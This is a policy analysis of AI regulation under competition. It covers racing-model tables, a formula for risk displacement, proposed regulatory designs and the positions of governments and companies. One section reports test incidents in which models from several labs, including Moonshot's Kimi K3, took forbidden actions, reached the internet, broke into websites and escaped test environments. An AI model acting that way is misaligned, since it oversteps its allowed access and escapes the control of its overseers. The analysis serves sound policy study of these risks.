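| Who must obey the rule | Winner | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Leader | 0.5 | 50% |
| Only the leader | Rival | Just under 0.3 | About 70% |
| Both teams | Leader | 0.7 | 30% |

In this example, a rule on the leader alone makes a disaster more likely, because the rival wins by taking fewer precautions, but the same rule on both teams makes a disaster less likely. If the leader alone had to be completely safe, the chance of disaster would also fall, to about 40 per cent, because the rival could overtake it at a safety level of almost 0.6. But the rival would still win, which is what many American critics want to prevent.

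Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more about capabilities can increase the danger. If capabilities range from 0 to 1 and e is again 0.8, two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, face a 37.5 per cent chance of disaster. If both know everyone's capability, the chance averages about 59 per cent. This gives a regulator some reason to keep capability scores confidential, but not compliance, since each team needs to know whether the other is obeying the rules.

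Unlike the teams in the model, real developers release many systems instead of racing for a single prize, and some safety work makes their products easier to sell. Anthropic's November delay shows that a company with strong competitors may still choose to slow down. The model is best used to see the direction of the pressure, since its percentages depend on numbers that nobody can observe.

### Whether total risk rises

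Set the total risk from AI before a rule at 1. Let s be the share that comes from the developers it binds and r the proportion by which it cuts their risk. Displacement, the movement of activity from those developers to others, raises everyone else's risk by a proportion g. The change in total risk is

−sr + (1 − s)g.

| Case | s | r | g | Change in total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule binds the developers with most of the risk | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.32 |
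| Most of the risk lies elsewhere | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | +0.06 |
| Rule adds paperwork but no safety | 0.7 | 0 | 0.1 | +0.03 |
| Most of the risk lies elsewhere, but rivals slow down too | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.05 | −0.14 |

Suppose the developers who comply with a rule account for a share s of total risk, the rule cuts their risk by a fraction r, and everyone else's risk rises by a fraction g. The rule raises total risk only if g is greater than sr / (1 − s). If compliant developers account for 70 per cent of the risk and the rule halves their share, that limit is about 1.17, so everyone else's risk would have to more than double. If they account for 20 per cent and the rule again halves their share, an increase of just over 12.5 per cent in everyone else's risk is enough.

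There appear to be no direct measurements of s, r or g, only of related quantities. Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese companies own just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power suggests that s could be high for a rule that binds American developers. But computing power is a poor measure of risk, because a small programme building weapons could be more dangerous than a large one serving customers.

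Testers can measure how far a safeguard reduces a model's success at a dangerous task, as Moonshot did for K3.1 Pro. That gives some idea of r for one safeguard on one model. It doesn't measure how often developers would have used the safeguard without a rule, or how much actual harm the safeguard prevents.

Researchers know the least about g. It depends on how much sooner developers not bound by the rule would catch up, or how much less careful they would be, because of the rule. The lag of open models shows only how soon others catch up. To estimate g, researchers would need to compare the progress of unbound developers with what would have happened without the rule. The main rules are too recent for that, and developers had many other reasons to speed up in 2026.

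The quantities also affect one another. A stricter rule may raise r and g together, and s changes whenever a new developer catches up. The formula adds all kinds of harm into one total, so it cannot show whether a small chance of human extinction matters more than frequent cyberattacks.

### Evidence on where the danger lies

Defenders of release rules reply that the most capable models come from developers the rules can reach, as the smaller size of Chinese training runs suggests. A danger that first appears in the most capable models, such as an AI escaping human control, would therefore probably appear at a company that American or European regulators can inspect.

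The reply is that the frontier developers keep that advantage for only a few months. If an open model matches a new ability after four months, people the rule doesn't cover will have it for 20 of the first 24 months. They may also have it without safeguards, so a slightly weaker open model could do more harm than the hosted model it copied. This argument is good for deliberate misuse but weaker for the risk of losing control of a new system, because the first accident could be the one that does serious harm.

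Defenders can also point to incidents since July 2026, in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta took unplanned or forbidden actions during tests, as all four companies have reported, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*. Some models reached the internet and broke into websites, though this had no significant consequences by the end of November. OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government portal, among other sites, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026).

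All four companies signed the White House accord and are among the world's best-funded developers. Their incidents are strong evidence that even developers willing to comply need supervision.

Publicly reported incidents are limited evidence that the companies reporting them are more dangerous than others, because an incident is counted only if the company notices and reports it. If ten developers each had one incident and only four reported theirs, the public record would show incidents only at those four. A covert state programme would report nothing. Such incidents are not confined to American companies, since Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, also escaped from a test environment.

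The incidents also happened before release, so r would be close to zero for this danger under a rule triggered by release. Mandatory tests could add to the danger if developers ran more hacking tests without better isolation. The incidents therefore support rules on testing and internal use more strongly than rules on release.

Another reply is that better security at the leading companies would make it harder for a covert programme to steal a finished model. In the formula, a security requirement lowers g and could make it negative. Anthropic is using part of its six-week delay to set up computing systems that better protect its weights.

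Companies can also make copying through ordinary accounts harder. Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate in testimony that Anthropic had barred companies whose majority owners are in restricted regions such as China, wherever the companies themselves are based. This prevents access through foreign subsidiaries, which some other developers still allow.

The counterargument is that no company can yet stop the best-equipped states. Anthropic has moved SL4, the security level meant to resist them, from its own commitments to its recommendations for the whole industry. Customers with false accounts can still collect a model's answers, as the 25,000 accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba suggest. Security also does not stop a developer from publishing its weights or a state from inventing the same methods itself. It can slow a covert programme, and perhaps make theft difficult enough to deter a less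 capable state, but it cannot keep a determined state from making progress.

### Designs that shift the burden

A high threshold exempts small developers from the rule. Anthropic recommends sparing them unnecessary work and suggests that a larger developer could submit one analysis for a whole category of models instead of one for each release. But a fixed threshold weakens as algorithms become more efficient. A regulator would eventually have to lower the threshold or add a test of model ability, and either change would bring smaller companies under the rule.

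A regulator could also offer faster review to developers with a good record. Suppose the ordinary review takes 30 days and the fast one takes 10, but the regulator randomly selects one in five fast-track models for the full review. A trusted developer would then wait 14 days on average instead of 30, but could not be sure of avoiding the full review.

The record would have to rest on outside checks, because fast review based on companies' own reports would reward good writing as much as safe development. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz warns that a company could easily game a required risk report. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's law and keeps a separate safety policy of its own.

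MacCarthy's proposal to make tests a condition of market access would also spread the cost to foreign competitors, who would gain less from staying outside the American testing regime. This raises s in the formula. The Decoder warns that such a requirement could severely restrict cheap Chinese open models or shut them out of the US market. American companies would then face less competition, and customers would lose a low-cost alternative. A regulator should therefore set the standard without giving American or foreign companies control over it.

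Reciprocal commitments address the fear of being the only one to obey. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. Wagman formerly chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. She proposes that the two governments agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI systems do by themselves. Both would slow or pause specified work when those signs appeared. Like a company weighing a fine, each government would need to expect that the risk of being caught and the consequences would outweigh the gain from cheating.

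A commitment that lapses whenever somebody else cheats can be fragile. If each of five other parties has an independent 10 per cent chance a year of facing a false accusation, the chance of at least one in a given year is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup> ≈ 41 per cent, and a single false accusation could end the whole agreement. The parties could reduce this danger by requiring an inspection before any obligation lapses, and by relaxing obligations one at a time. Duties that apply until someone proves a breach also stay in force when the evidence is uncertain, whereas duties that apply only after everyone proves compliance would not start.

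Only rules that bind governments deal directly with covert state programmes. If such a rule raised s from 0.2 to 0.6 while r stayed at 0.5 and g at 0.2, the change in total risk would fall from +0.06 to −0.22. This assumes that governments obey, which is far from certain when inspectors do not know where to look.

| Design | Main effect | Reaches a covert state programme? |
|---|---|---|
| High threshold | Removes costs from small developers | No |
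| Faster review for proven compliance | Reduces delay for careful developers | No |
| Market access tied to testing | Brings foreign sellers under the rule | No |
| Reciprocal commitments | Reduce the fear of slowing down alone | Only if the parties are states and can detect cheating |
| Rules on governments | Bring military and intelligence models under the rule | Yes, if inspectors can find them |

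### What governments, companies and campaigners want

The Trump administration mostly accepts the claim that regulation would make America lose its lead. In September Trump said that "whoever wins with AI wins", and that winning would itself help to address the risks (*US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*, 2026). At a summit in Shenzhen in November he again opposed any measure to "control and stifle" the technology. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* contrasts that speech with new American restrictions on renting chips to Chinese companies, announced days earlier. The administration is therefore willing to burden foreign rivals but not to bind American developers by law.

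The Chinese government presents the problem as unequal access. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes Xi Jinping as saying that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He has promoted open-source AI, offered help to developing countries and proposed an open-source community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. China is therefore likely to see an American test for foreign models as a trade barrier, particularly if Chinese officials have no part in setting it. But its support for openness has limits, since its draft export controls would restrict its own leading models.

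The leading American developers have moved towards supporting binding rules. In June OpenAI called for a national safety framework with mandatory testing by CAISI before release, independent audits and whistleblower protections. According to The Decoder, this probably reflects both real concern and commercial interest. Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulators' help.

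Amodei still considers a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that a federal law should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed, and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits. Amodei answers the objection about China by arguing that the United States has a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down. He supports three bills for that purpose, including the Chip Security Act. Combining precautions with efforts to slow China makes sense in the racing model, because a larger lead lets the leader take more care. It also suits an American company that would face weaker foreign competition.

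*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes extending the American lead to allow more time to manage risks, while developing technology to verify agreements between governments that do not trust each other. These two aims can conflict if Beijing concludes that signing an agreement would mean giving up its chance to catch up.

Many campaigners think the leading companies carry too light a burden. Nolan reports that more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, calling for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe laboratory. *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* cites polling in which about eight in ten Americans supported more regulation of AI, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and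 independents. This general support does not show how much delay or expense the public would accept if foreign rivals faced neither.
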